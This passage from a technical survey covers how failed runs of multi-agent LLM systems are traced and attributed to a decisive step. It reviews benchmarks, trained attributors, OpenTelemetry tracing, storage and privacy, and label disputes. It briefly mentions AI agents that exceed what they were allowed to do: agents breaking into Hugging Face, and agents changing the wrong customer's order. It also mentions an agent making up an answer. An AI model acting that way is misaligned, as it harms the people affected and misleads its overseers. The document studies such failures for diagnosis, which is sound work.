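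Grafting needs labels to choose the locators, but it doesn't need one for the new log. It raised step accuracy above the best prompting method for all seven models, to 22–38% on short logs and 11–29% on long ones. Its results for agent accuracy were weaker. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, grafting identified the right agent in 9 of the 28 long runs, compared with 18 for the best prompting method.

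This is better evidence than the probe alone, because the heads' attention is part of the model's normal computation and changing the writer heads changed the answer. But the graft pushes the reply toward the heads' vote, so its score mostly measures how good that vote is. It doesn't show that the model had already reached a conclusion that it didn't state. The experiment also requires access to a model's internals, so nobody outside the companies that make GPT-5.6 and Claude can repeat it on those models. Their stated answers are already about as accurate as the small models' probes.

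### Training a model for the job

If labelled logs help a simple probe, more of them might produce a good specialist model. People label logs slowly, so each group that has trained such a model found its own way to get more of them, and each method has a weakness.

Zhang and colleagues applied the definition of a decisive step almost literally. For each failed run, they gave a model the correct solution and had it propose a small correction at the first step, then reran the agents from there. If the new run failed, the model moved on to the second step, and so on until a run succeeded. They also planted errors in successful runs and kept the ones that then failed. This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train AgenTracer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

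Rerunning follows the definition more closely than reading does, but it can label the wrong step by chance. Agents choose their actions partly at random, and the procedure stops at the first success. Suppose one rerun in ten succeeds for reasons unrelated to the correction. If five harmless steps come before the real error, the chance that the procedure labels one of them as the error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

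During training, half of the model's reward was for naming the right agent and half was for naming the right step. An answer d steps away from the labelled step received exp(−d²/2) of the step reward, which is 61% for a miss by one step and 14% for a miss by two.

Without the reference answers, AgenTracer-8B found the labelled step in 37.3% of the short logs and 20.7% of the long ones. The model it started from found it in 5.6% and 3.4%, so the gain was large for a small model. But AgenTracer-8B's lead over the large models of the day was narrower than the paper suggests. It found the step in 12 of the 58 long logs, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 11. On the short logs, Sonnet 4 did slightly better than AgenTracer-8B.

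An example in *AgenTracer* closely resembles the refund run. Agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula, but a web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2. The untrained model's diagnosis was a code error at step 6. Sonnet 4's was that the problem at step 6 might have deeper causes, and AgenTracer-8B identified step 2. When the team passed AgenTracer's diagnoses back to failing systems over three rounds, their scores rose by 4.8 to 14.2 points.

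In *StepFinder* (2026), a language model generates a fictional failed run together with its label. This is cheap, and the run doesn't need to be labelled afterwards, but the failures are limited to the kinds a model generates.

Jin and colleagues collected real failures and had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the whole log and name the step that caused the failure. All the valid answers agreed for 766 of the 1,496 failed runs, and two of three agreed for another 346. People decided the remaining 384. Agreement among the models is weak evidence that they found the right step, because models that read the whole log often miss it, and all three may pick the same conspicuous mistake.

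ReCast uses a model's activations to find the failed step instead of asking the model for an answer. It runs the log through Qwen3.5-27B, collects activations from several layers, and compares them with activations from successful runs. A small trained network then scores each step. ReCast found the failed step in 45.4% of the short logs and 33.3% of the long ones. The best competing method in the same test, CHIEF, which organizes the log into a graph of causes, found it in 39.8% and 24.1%. These scores are based on Who&When's human labels, so the gain is real even if some of the training labels are wrong.

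However, ReCast was compared with relatively small or cheap models. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% and 35.7% with prompting alone. The two studies used different subsets of the logs, and with margins of error this wide, the results don't establish which is better. But they suggest that a team with access to a strong model may gain little accuracy from training its own specialist.

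ReCast ranks all the steps, so it can also produce a shortlist. On CaptainAgent runs from another benchmark, TraceElephant, its first choice was right 36% of the time, and the labelled step was among its top five 78% of the time. A shortlist may be more useful than a single guess to an engineer who will read the log anyway, although five steps can be a large part of a short log.

A trained model's high score may depend on how closely the test runs resemble its training data. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on information about each step and the record of the agent that took it. The model found the failed step in 63% of held-out runs from AgenTracer's collection. When Jin and colleagues trained the same design on their own collection and tested it on Who&When, it found 26% on short logs and 22% on long ones. ReCast itself scored 91% on *Who&When Pro* after training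 on other runs from that benchmark, twice its best score on Who&When. A company whose failures don't resemble the training data should expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

### Directing the search

Other researchers change the model's input without changing the model itself. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on handoffs, where one agent uses another's output. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer.

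BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, keeping at most two per step. It then classifies each dependency by whether the later step used the earlier one faithfully, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one. The model receives these findings with the full log and chooses the step at fault. In the passenger's log, a correct audit would show that step 5 misread step 3 and that step 6 inherited the error from step 5.

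On 1,228 failed runs from five sets, BLADE's step accuracy was 2.2 to 11.1 points higher than when the same model read the whole log on its own. Knowing only which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Adding the findings about how agents used the information raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. Auditing every possible pair meant checking at least four times as many handoffs, but it was no better on three of the four sets where Guo and colleagues tried it.

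Removing irrelevant steps before a model judges the rest can also help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this filtering improved all six methods it was added to. GPT-5's step accuracy rose by 13.6 points, and the best combination reached 50.0%.

On very long logs, a model may never read the relevant part. The Who&When logs are short by current standards, with a median length of 2,400 tokens. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, investigators had to work through more than 70,000 messages and files. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of a record that needed repeated readings, each of which turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed.

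Their method, Continual Search, lets the judge open parts of the record with tools. After giving its first diagnosis, the judge receives three more prompts with instructions to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it hasn't read. In a control condition, the prompts contain only an instruction to reconsider. The table gives the scores for the first and final diagnoses. Each benchmark has its own scoring rule, so scores are comparable only within a row.

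| Benchmark (median log length) | Judge | First diagnosis | Reconsidering | Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix (286,000 tokens) | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL (100,000 tokens) | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| Who&When, short logs (2,400 tokens) | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
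| Who&When, short logs | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

On the long records, the extra searching helped both judges. Opus 4.8 gained little from reconsidering without searching, which suggests that its improvement came from the new evidence. On TRAIL, Opus had read about 20,000 distinct tokens by its first diagnosis and 24,000 by the end, about a quarter of a typical record. But for GPT-5.5 on MegaRCA-Mix, reconsidering helped as much as searching, so new evidence doesn't explain every gain. MegaRCA-Mix has only 50 runs, each with a human label for the kind of fault, so its scores are not step accuracies.

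On Who&When, the same prompts reduced GPT-5.5's correct answers from 65 out of 126 to 55. Raj and colleagues think this happened because the judge had already read the whole log, so further prompts added no new evidence and only pressured it to change its answer. An airline using this method could therefore reserve it for records that the judge hasn't finished reading.

Asking a model repeatedly from scratch doesn't have the same effect. On TRAIL, a majority vote over four separate diagnoses by Opus 4.8 scored 0.430, while a single diagnosis scored 0.482. The vote also cost nearly twice as much as Continual Search. A panel of four different models scored 0.431.

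## What tracing software records and what it leaves out

A model that diagnoses a failed run has only the record of that run to use as evidence. If the record leaves out the input an agent received before it acted, the model may attribute the error to the agent ignoring a document that never reached it. The contents of the record depend on the tracing software, its settings and what the company is willing to store.

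### How a run becomes a trace

To trace an agent, programmers instrument it by adding code that records when each operation starts and ends. Libraries can do much of this automatically by wrapping the functions that call the model. Each operation becomes a span with a name, start time, end time and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. In the airline's assistant, the whole run is a parent span, and every model call, search and tool call within it is a child. Tracing software uses the parent identifiers to draw the run as a tree.

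OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for the data in a span, so that one company's software can read another's traces. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, searches and tool calls, and gives each field a requirement level. Every model call must include the type of operation and the provider's name. It should also include the model requested, the model that answered, the numbers of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped. A tool call should include the tool's name and, if it failed, the type of error.

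Some of these fields could identify a cause on their own. For example, if the requested model and the answering model differ, someone has swapped the model. The provider's name is less reliable. OpenTelemetry notes that it may not match the company that supplied the model, because many hosts offer their models through the same interface. An engineer looking for the host-related errors that OpenRouter found might therefore also need the server's address.

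By default, instrumentation should not capture instructions, users' messages or the model's replies unless someone turns this on, because they are often long and may be private. The arguments and results of tool calls, search queries and the list of documents a search returned are also opt-in. A company that installs tracing and keeps the default settings will learn that its assistant called the refund tool, but not how much it refunded or for which booking.

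The conventions' official status is also still "Development", so field names may change. Libraries that use version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names by default, so two agents in the same company can record the same fact differently. OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for the conventions in May 2026 (OpenTelemetry, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing model traffic, reports that they still had no official release on August 21.

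### The refund run as a trace

Here is how the refund run might look with these fields. The times and token counts are invented.

| Span | Default fields | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run (parent) | 5.6 s, no error | Passenger's request, final reply |
| – Model call 1 | Model name, 1.1 s, 1,850 tokens in, 40 out | Instructions, request, the model's decision to search |
| – Search | Name of the collection, 0.3 s, no error | Query, document identifiers and relevance scores |
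| – Model call 2 | Model name, 2.4 s, 2,700 tokens in, 160 out | All of the above, the text of the policy page, the refund call |
| – Refund tool | Tool name, 0.5 s, no error | Booking number, $90, "success" |
| – Model call 3 | Model name, 1.2 s, 2,910 tokens in, 70 out | The whole history, the reply to the passenger |

The default fields show the order of events, how long each took and that nothing crashed. The 850-token increase between the first two model calls suggests that the search returned some text. But this column could look the same if the passenger really had been owed cash.

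With the opt-in fields, the engineer can read the page that the model received and check whether the model's conclusion follows from it. She can also see whether the model wrote a poor query or the retriever ranked the wrong page first. She could not learn this from knowing only that step 2 was decisive. Even full capture stores only the reasoning text that the model's provider returns, and the provider may withhold or summarize the reasoning.

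No field in the trace marks the policy as outdated. Under the conventions, each document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, and last year's page can score highly. If the page includes a date, the engineer might notice it. Otherwise she has to compare the page with the current policy, which the assistant never opened. The airline could make this easier by adding a custom field for the date each page took effect.

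The trace also has no span for checking whether the policy was current, because the assistant never did this. It is hard to tell from a missing span whether the agent skipped a step or ran it in code that nobody instrumented. OpenTelemetry encourages programmers to add spans by hand for tools that run inside their own code, since automatic instrumentation may not cover them. If the search and the refund tool ran locally and the airline traced its assistant only at a gateway, a server that all its model traffic passes through, it would record the three model calls but no spans for the search or the refund tool. Wang makes the same point about TrueFoundry's own gateway.

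A run can also fail when every span succeeds. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run agents in production, describes a scheduling agent for a medical practice. A patient wants to move an appointment but keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first, then finds no new slot. Every call returns a success code. In another example, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it, again without an error.

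Wang and colleagues present both examples as failures that conventional monitoring misses. In the medical example, even the default fields show the cancellation coming before the confirmation, so the practice only needs a rule that flags this order. Detecting the failure in the expenses example requires the content of the spans and a judgment about what counts as a conference activity.

### Finding 841 errors in 148 traces

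A model may miss errors in records like these even when the records contain enough evidence to find them. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find errors in 148 traces in an OpenTelemetry-based format. Some traces came from a multi-agent research system answering GAIA questions, and the rest came from a single agent that repairs software. The researchers gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes.

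Four annotators with experience in software debugging found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. A trace took 30 to 40 minutes to label, which comes to 74–99 hours for all 148. The errors fall into three groups:

- reasoning errors, such as inventing facts, misreading a tool's output, choosing the wrong tool or ignoring an instruction;
- system execution errors, such as missing passwords, timeouts and limits on the number of requests;
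- planning and coordination errors, such as losing track of earlier instructions, repeating the same call or drifting away from the task.

Badly formatted output and failures to follow instructions account for 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. System errors are rare, but Deshpande and colleagues point out that a single one can end a run.

Message content can reveal a step that an agent never took, as one of the errors shows. An agent in the research system wrote that it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but the code it then wrote only printed the task on the screen. A trace without message content would show that the code ran successfully, but not that the agent had intended to call the search agent.

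TRAIL's labels cover every error the annotators noticed, from a printing mistake that wastes one step to an invented answer, whether or not it affected the result. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can find and classify errors, but not whether it can identify which one caused a failure. Since agents often recover from their mistakes, an engineer with a complete list of errors could still have to do most of the work of finding the cause.

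The main scores are category F1, which measures how well the judge's error types match the annotators'; location accuracy, the share of spans the judge named that the annotators also marked; and joint accuracy, the share of reported errors with both the right span and the right type. In 2025 the best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a joint accuracy of 18% on the research traces and 5% on the coding traces. OpenAI's o3 reached 9% on the research traces but could not process the coding traces, which averaged over 600,000 tokens and exceeded its input limit.

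In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They also tried another method, in which GPT-5.4 grades each span separately and then assesses the run as a whole. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Research: type (F1) | Research: location | Research: joint | Coding: type (F1) | Coding: location | Coding: joint |
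|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (2025) | 38.9 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 14.8 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 35.2 | 33.6 | 10.6 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 23.8 | 25.9 | 8.7 | 33.0 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 43.4 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 50.4 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 54.7 | 82.3 | 61.6 | 69.8 | 86.0 | 63.8 |

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method, rather than the model's ability, limits judges. The same model does far better when it reads one span at a time, and this method works on traces of any length. The newer whole-trace judges skipped the 23–29% of coding traces that were too long for them, so their scores cover only the shorter traces and are probably too high.

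However, the gap in location accuracy may exaggerate the difference in judgment. A judge that reads the whole trace has to copy a span's identifier correctly, and identifiers are strings such as 9a55a664a0a9a9d8. A program that submits one span at a time already has the identifier. Across the benchmark, 575 of the 1,987 spans contain an error, so naming spans at random would be right about 29% of the time. Unless errors are much rarer in the coding traces, scores of 0–7% suggest that the judges often gave a wrong identifier for an error they had found. The F1 score for error types doesn't depend on identifiers, and the method still made large gains by that measure, raising GPT-5.4 from 43% to 55% on research traces and from 50% to 70% on coding traces.

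The annotators' labels are also inconsistent. In one trace, the model repeatedly called a scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators assigned the first two errors to the tool's span and the next to the model's span, although the model had made the same mistake each time. Madvil and colleagues report this problem themselves. They work for Deepchecks and were testing their company's framework, so an independent replication would be useful.

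They also give an example of why grading spans separately isn't enough. An agent had to find two airflow measurements in a YouTube video, failed, and made up an answer. The annotators found four errors: a badly formed tool call, poor search results, repeated useless calls, and the made-up answer. Grading the spans one by one missed the poor search results and the repeated calls. Grading the run as a whole missed only the badly formed call.

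### What a judge loses without the inputs

In the passenger's log from the previous section, the searcher finds the current policy at step 3 and the planner misapplies it at step 5. Suppose the harness had trimmed the history before step 5 and cut out the policy. A log of what each agent wrote would look the same, and a reader would blame the planner for misreading a page it never received, when the fault was in the harness's context management.

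Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that Who&When has this weakness because it stores agents' outputs without the inputs behind them. They examined its 184 failed runs and judged that in at least 21% of them, or about 39 runs, a developer could not reliably identify the responsible step from the outputs alone. Annotators had to guess what the agents had seen in those runs. A method can still score above 79% by matching the annotators' guesses, but those matches are weak evidence that its diagnoses are correct.

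The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-agent. A program placed between each system and its model stored every request and response. The record for each run includes the full input, output and any tool activity at each step, as well as the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the code that connects them.

The team then removed parts of the record and measured how often a GPT-4o judge still found the agent and step at fault. The judge could open individual steps and was given the correct answer to the original task.

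| Record | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |

With the full trace, the judge found the labelled step in about 67 of the 220 runs, compared with about 37 when it had only the outputs. Chen and colleagues report this difference of 13 percentage points as a 76% improvement by dividing it by the lower score. Removing the inputs lowered the score by 11 points and removing the metadata lowered it by 7, but removing both lowered it by only 13. The inputs and metadata evidently overlap, perhaps because an agent's prompt appears in both. A company that can store only one of them should probably keep the inputs.

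Since the judge, the runs and the labels stayed the same, the missing information caused the drop. The size of the drop might be different with a stronger judge than GPT-4o, which is an old model by 2026 standards. A stronger judge might use the inputs better or work out more of what is missing. The experiment also somewhat favors full traces, because the annotators read full traces when they chose the labels.

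Even with everything recorded, the judge missed seven steps in ten. It missed early mistakes in Magentic-One especially often, finding 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later search fails, even when the plan is recorded in full.

Rerunning the agents raised step accuracy only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs. When the judge did not have the correct answer to the task, the gain was 1.5 points. For each run, the judge proposed up to three suspect steps. The software replayed the run up to each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected error, and checked the next three steps. It stopped there because longer reruns added more random variation, so the check tested whether the agent's behavior improved over those steps, not whether the task would have succeeded.

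TraceElephant also uses a different definition of the decisive step. In Who&When, it is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. In TraceElephant it is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable,

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

If a later agent has the job of catching an error, the run is recoverable until that agent misses it. Under this rule, the decisive step in the passenger's log would be step 7 if the checker's job included comparing the total with the policy. Under the Who&When rule, it is step 5. Step accuracies on the two benchmarks therefore measure somewhat different things.

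Taken literally, the formula would place most decisive steps very late, because an agent's actions are partly random and a lucky sequence of them could usually still lead to a correct result until the final answer goes out. In practice, the annotators judged who should have caught the error. Their first-pass agreement on the step was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and they settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

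A company that keeps OpenTelemetry's default settings records timings and token counts but not the agents' outputs, which even the least detailed record in this experiment contained. Timings and token counts can help locate a slow or crashed step but are little help with a wrong answer.

### Logs, checkpoints and the model's internals

Traces are one of several records that a company can keep. Wang and colleagues compare five:

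| Record | What it holds | Use in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Totals over time, such as cost, speed and error rates | Could show a rise in cash refunds after a faulty update |
| Logs | Messages that programmers chose to write at certain points | Could carry a warning, if someone had written a date check |
| Traces | The linked steps of one run | Show which search came before the payment |
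| Checkpoints | The agent's memory, its surroundings and intermediate results at one moment | Let an engineer restore the run just before the search |
| Model-level data | Internal values, such as the probability of each token | Might show that the model was unsure about the policy |

A log can be the most direct evidence of a fault if a programmer anticipated it. In the survey's example, a customer is owed $1,299 for a defective product. One agent approves the refund but returns the explanation under the label "reason", where the payment system expects "refund_reason_code". The log records a warning about the mismatch, and the payment request fails a third of a second later. An engineer who looked only at the failed request might blame the agent that sent it. The warning points to the agent that wrote the label, but it exists only because someone had written a check for missing labels.

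Checkpoints let an engineer return to a point in the run and try something else. A trace of the refund run might not be enough to restart it, even if it includes the text of every message, because the database has changed since then. The airline could collect model-level data only if it ran an open model on its own servers.

The survey lists 17 observability tools, which collect and display such records. Most are built around metrics, logs and traces. Wang and colleagues consider checkpoints and model-level data promising additions to current practice. The tools differ in what they accept and display. Arize, for example, says its AX product reads messages, token counts, and tool inputs and outputs from OpenTelemetry spans. AX can display only the messages that the airline's software has captured.

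Errors in simple cases can be easy to locate with a detailed record. Wang and colleagues planted one bad decision, such as choosing the wrong order, in each of 72 short workflows of about eight tool steps. They recorded messages, tool calls, errors and system state, and a model identified the exact step in all 72. The lower figure of 30% on TraceElephant probably reflects the task more than the record, since TraceElephant's runs are longer and their errors were not planted.

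The same experiment gives a reason to examine the record while the agent is still working. When repair began only after a run had failed, the final state was correct in 99% of the 96 runs, but only 50% of runs were free of unsafe actions, since a repair can't undo a change to the wrong customer's order. Interrupting the agent as soon as a monitor detected a problem raised the share of runs without unsafe actions to 87.5%. The airline's trace might help it correct its policy pages, but only after it has lost the $90.

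### Cost, privacy and retention

Full traces grow quickly because an agent usually sends the whole history to the model at every call. If each of n calls adds m tokens to the history, the stored inputs come to

m × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. Twenty calls that each add 1,000 tokens produce 210,000 tokens of stored input, although the history contains only 20,000 different ones. For the refund run, the three inputs come to 7,460 tokens, or about 30 kilobytes of text, and a million such runs would fit on a laptop. A million coding traces of the average length in TRAIL would take up about 2.5 terabytes.

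Storing each message once and keeping a list of the messages that went into each call would remove most of the repetition. The list would also show whether the harness had cut anything before the model saw it. OpenTelemetry similarly recommends that busy production systems store the text separately and keep only a reference to it in the span. Its conventions do not yet include a common format for these references. They also allow software to shorten long messages, which saves space but can remove the text that would have explained a failure.

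Separate storage also allows separate access, so an engineer can study timings and errors without being able to read what passengers wrote. This protects passengers but can slow the investigation of a live fault. Some products remove text before it leaves the company. Wang describes a setting in TrueFoundry's gateway that strips inputs and outputs from exported traces and keeps the token counts, timings and model names. Eom, Groves and colleagues write in *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* that companies can also redact data within their own network before sending it to Datadog.

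TraceElephant avoided most of these problems by using public test questions and a browser with no personal history. The team also removed file paths and possible personal details, and inspected every trace before release. An airline's traces contain names, bookings and complaints, so it can't publish them or keep them as freely.

The airline could still keep much of the evidence that matters for the refund run. The policy page is public, so storing its identifier, version and full text reveals nothing about the passenger. The airline could replace her name and booking number with codes and keep the purchase date, the cancellation date and the amount. A rule that deletes all text would remove the policy page along with her name, leaving the engineer with only timings.

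The conventions don't set how long to keep trace data, so the airline has to decide. Complaints and audits can arrive long after a run. If the airline deletes traces after 30 days and an auditor asks about the $90 after 60, nobody can reconstruct what the assistant read. Even a saved trace may not be enough if it holds only the page's identifier. If the airline has since replaced the page but kept the identifier, an engineer who looks it up will find this year's policy and may wrongly conclude that the model misread it.

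## Whether a failure has a single cause

Two engineers who read the same complete trace can name different steps as the cause of a failure. Most attribution benchmarks nevertheless give each run one label and count every other answer as wrong. The assumption of a single cause is still current in October 2026, when *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes failed runs of up to hundreds of steps in which one early decision introduces the fatal error.

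The formal definition of a decisive step picks the earliest one when a run has several, but it doesn't cover a run that has none. Suppose agents are calculating a refund for a passenger who paid in euros. One agent looks up the wrong fare, another looks up the wrong exchange rate, and a third multiplies the two. Correcting either error alone leaves the refund wrong, so neither step is decisive. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that searches for such cases by rerunning the agents with each single repair, then with pairs of repairs. The two steps in a pair must come from different agents, must not have influenced each other, and must both feed into some later step.

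### Disputed labels in Who&When

The labels in Who&When come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). In *DoVer*, a Microsoft study mainly about editing failed runs and continuing them, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated that paper's test to find out why models did so badly on it.

Some of GPT-4o's errors came from the prompt, which did not number the steps. The model named a step number beyond the end of the log in 14% of the long logs and 21% of the short ones. When the researchers numbered the steps, its step accuracy rose from 6% to 21% on long logs and from 15% to 40% on short ones.

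Another part was the labels. Under the annotators' guidelines, which Ma and colleagues added to their prompt, the annotator picks one agent and then that agent's first mistake. If several agents made mistakes, the annotator picks the agent whose mistake was most serious. If no agent made an obvious mistake, the annotator should still "decide one single agent in your mind". Every run therefore gets a label, whether or not it has a single cause. The most serious mistake also may not be the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

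Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long runs and judged the labels of 14 to be uncertain, for reasons that sometimes overlapped.

In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and mistakes. One task was to name the architects of a Chicago landmark, starting from an entry on NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day website. The agents scrolled through the archive, tried a calendar, went back to scrolling, and finally tried to work out the web address. The labeled step is step 32, where the browsing agent did not scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed. But a correction during the calendar attempt, some 20 steps later, might also have led to a correct answer.

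In five runs, both the agent that gave an instruction and the agent that received it were at fault. During the calendar attempt, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated without reporting that the control was missing.

In seven runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. In one of them, the labelled step was step 4, but the only problem the reviewers noted was at step 24, where a content filter blocked a call to the model.

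Each model tried every run three times. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 24 of 45 answers (53%) on the 15 clear runs and in 3 of 42 (7%) on the 14 uncertain ones. GPT-4o named it 44% of the time on the clear runs and 24% on the uncertain ones.

Disputed labels probably explain only part of this gap. Three of the uncertain runs are about 130 steps long, and models generally do worse on long logs. Ma and colleagues examined the labels after comparing them with the models' answers, which may have drawn their attention to the runs that models got wrong. In five of the 15 clear runs, the labelled step is the point where a content filter blocked a model call, which is presumably easy to spot.

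Labels of this last kind may be undisputed, but they attribute to an agent a failure that its provider caused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the harness, not an agent, produced the final answer in almost half of the runs in one benchmark split. It recommends that benchmarks mark such runs, because otherwise a method could score well by learning to blame the browsing agent for a provider's error.

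### Three experts and 289 logs

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements between annotators instead of resolving them. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, the two systems that produced the logs in Who&When. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, read every log independently. They marked each step they considered a failure, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. This took each expert about 115 hours.

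Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked as a failure, 16% were marked by all three, 28% by two, and 56% by only one. Pairs of experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In the researchers' example, an agent could attempt a task by searching the web or by writing code. An expert who expects a web search marks the decision to write code as a failure, while another accepts it.

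The experts were asked to mark every incorrect action, including repetitions of the same mistake. Nobody asked them to choose the decisive step, so these figures don't show that they disagree about it. Suppose all three experts mark step 5 in the passenger's log from earlier, where the planner misapplies the refund policy. One also marks the outdated policy at step 2, another marks the checker's oversight at step 7, and the third marks the wrong answer at step 8. Three of the four marked steps, or 75%, then have a mark from only one expert, although all three experts agree on the step that matters most.

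MP-Bench ranks the steps in each log by how many experts marked them. A model reads the log three times, and its three answers produce a ranking in the same way. The score compares the two rankings and gives most weight to the top places. In its simpler version, the model's ranking earns

r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + r₃/log₂4 + …

where r₁ is the number of experts who marked the step that the model ranks first, r₂ the number who marked its second step, and so on. Dividing by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

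Suppose all three experts mark step 5, two mark step 7 and one marks step 2. The perfect ranking gets 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. A model that lists only step 7 and then step 5 gets 2 + 1.89 = 3.89, so its score is 3.89 / 4.76 = 0.82. On a benchmark with step 5 as the only label, its first choice would score zero. A model that lists only step 7 and then step 2, missing step 5, would still score 0.55.

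The table gives this score for the top five places.

| Model | Long logs | Short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |

In and colleagues conclude that models are good at failure attribution, and that earlier benchmarks underestimated them by assuming each failure has a single cause. Most models did score well above chance, though o3-mini did no better than a random ranking on the short logs. But the comparison with earlier benchmarks is weak, because it relies on older results from Who&When, which used different models, different logs and a different measure. A direct test would score the same answers to the same logs twice, once assuming a single cause and once allowing several.

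### Accepting several answers

Accepting more steps as correct makes a random guess more likely to be right. In an eight-step log, a random guess matches a single labelled step 12.5% of the time and one of three accepted steps 37.5% of the time. A higher score is evidence of skill only if it rises by more than the score from random guessing does.

In one experiment, some failures had more than one cause. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, dropped the requirement that correcting a single step would save the run. In 88 failed runs of a tool-using agent, they labelled every step with an error that contributed to the failure and was never corrected. The runs had 1.56 such steps on average and up to 12. GPT-5 named at least one of them in 25% of runs, while a randomly chosen step was one of them in 28%. On Who&When, where only one step per run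 is the right answer, GPT-5 found it in 27.5% of runs, compared with 13.7% for a random step.

The two sets of runs also differ in length (about 7 steps against 20), and guessing is easier on the shorter ones. Still, GPT-5 gained nothing from having more acceptable answers. Letting a method name several steps also makes guessing easier, which inflates its score. Yeh and colleagues' detector found a labelled step in 78% of the 88 runs when it could name three steps. In a seven-step run with two labelled steps, three steps chosen at random would include at least one labelled step 71% of the time.

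MP-Bench therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. Models show real skill at finding steps that experts object to, but they now show it in single-label tests too, where the best models find about half of the labelled steps in short logs.

### Checking failed runs against the database

Both disputes so far rest on people's readings of logs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, instead used a mechanical check that involves no judgment or model calls. Each τ-bench task comes with reference actions that leave the simulated company's database in the correct state. For each step of a failed run, a program replays the agent's actions up to that step, applies the remaining reference actions, and checks whether the database still ends up correct. If the result changes from correct to incorrect at some step,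 that step is the decisive one.

The answer changed in 66 of 596 failed runs, or 11%. These runs contained a *harmful action*, a change to the database after which the reference actions could no longer produce the right result. The other 530 were *omissions*, in which the agent stopped or handed over the task without doing anything that made success impossible.

In the refund run, paying the $90 in cash was a harmful action because issuing the credit afterwards would not recover the money. If the assistant had instead looked up the booking and transferred the passenger to a human, the failure would have been an omission, since the airline could still issue her credit. In a typical omission in the study, the agent reasons, looks up the customer's details, reasons again and transfers the customer to a human. In some runs, the agent only makes the transfer.

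The 11% figure comes from a weak agent, Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs and often gave up. The share of its failures with a verifiable decisive step was 36% on airline tasks and 2% on retail tasks. For GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench, the share was 63% on retail tasks and 87% on telecom tasks. For a coding agent, it was 8% when the test was whether the software would pass its tests after the reference repair, and 52% when the test was only whether the repair could still be applied. These shares vary too much to support a general rate.

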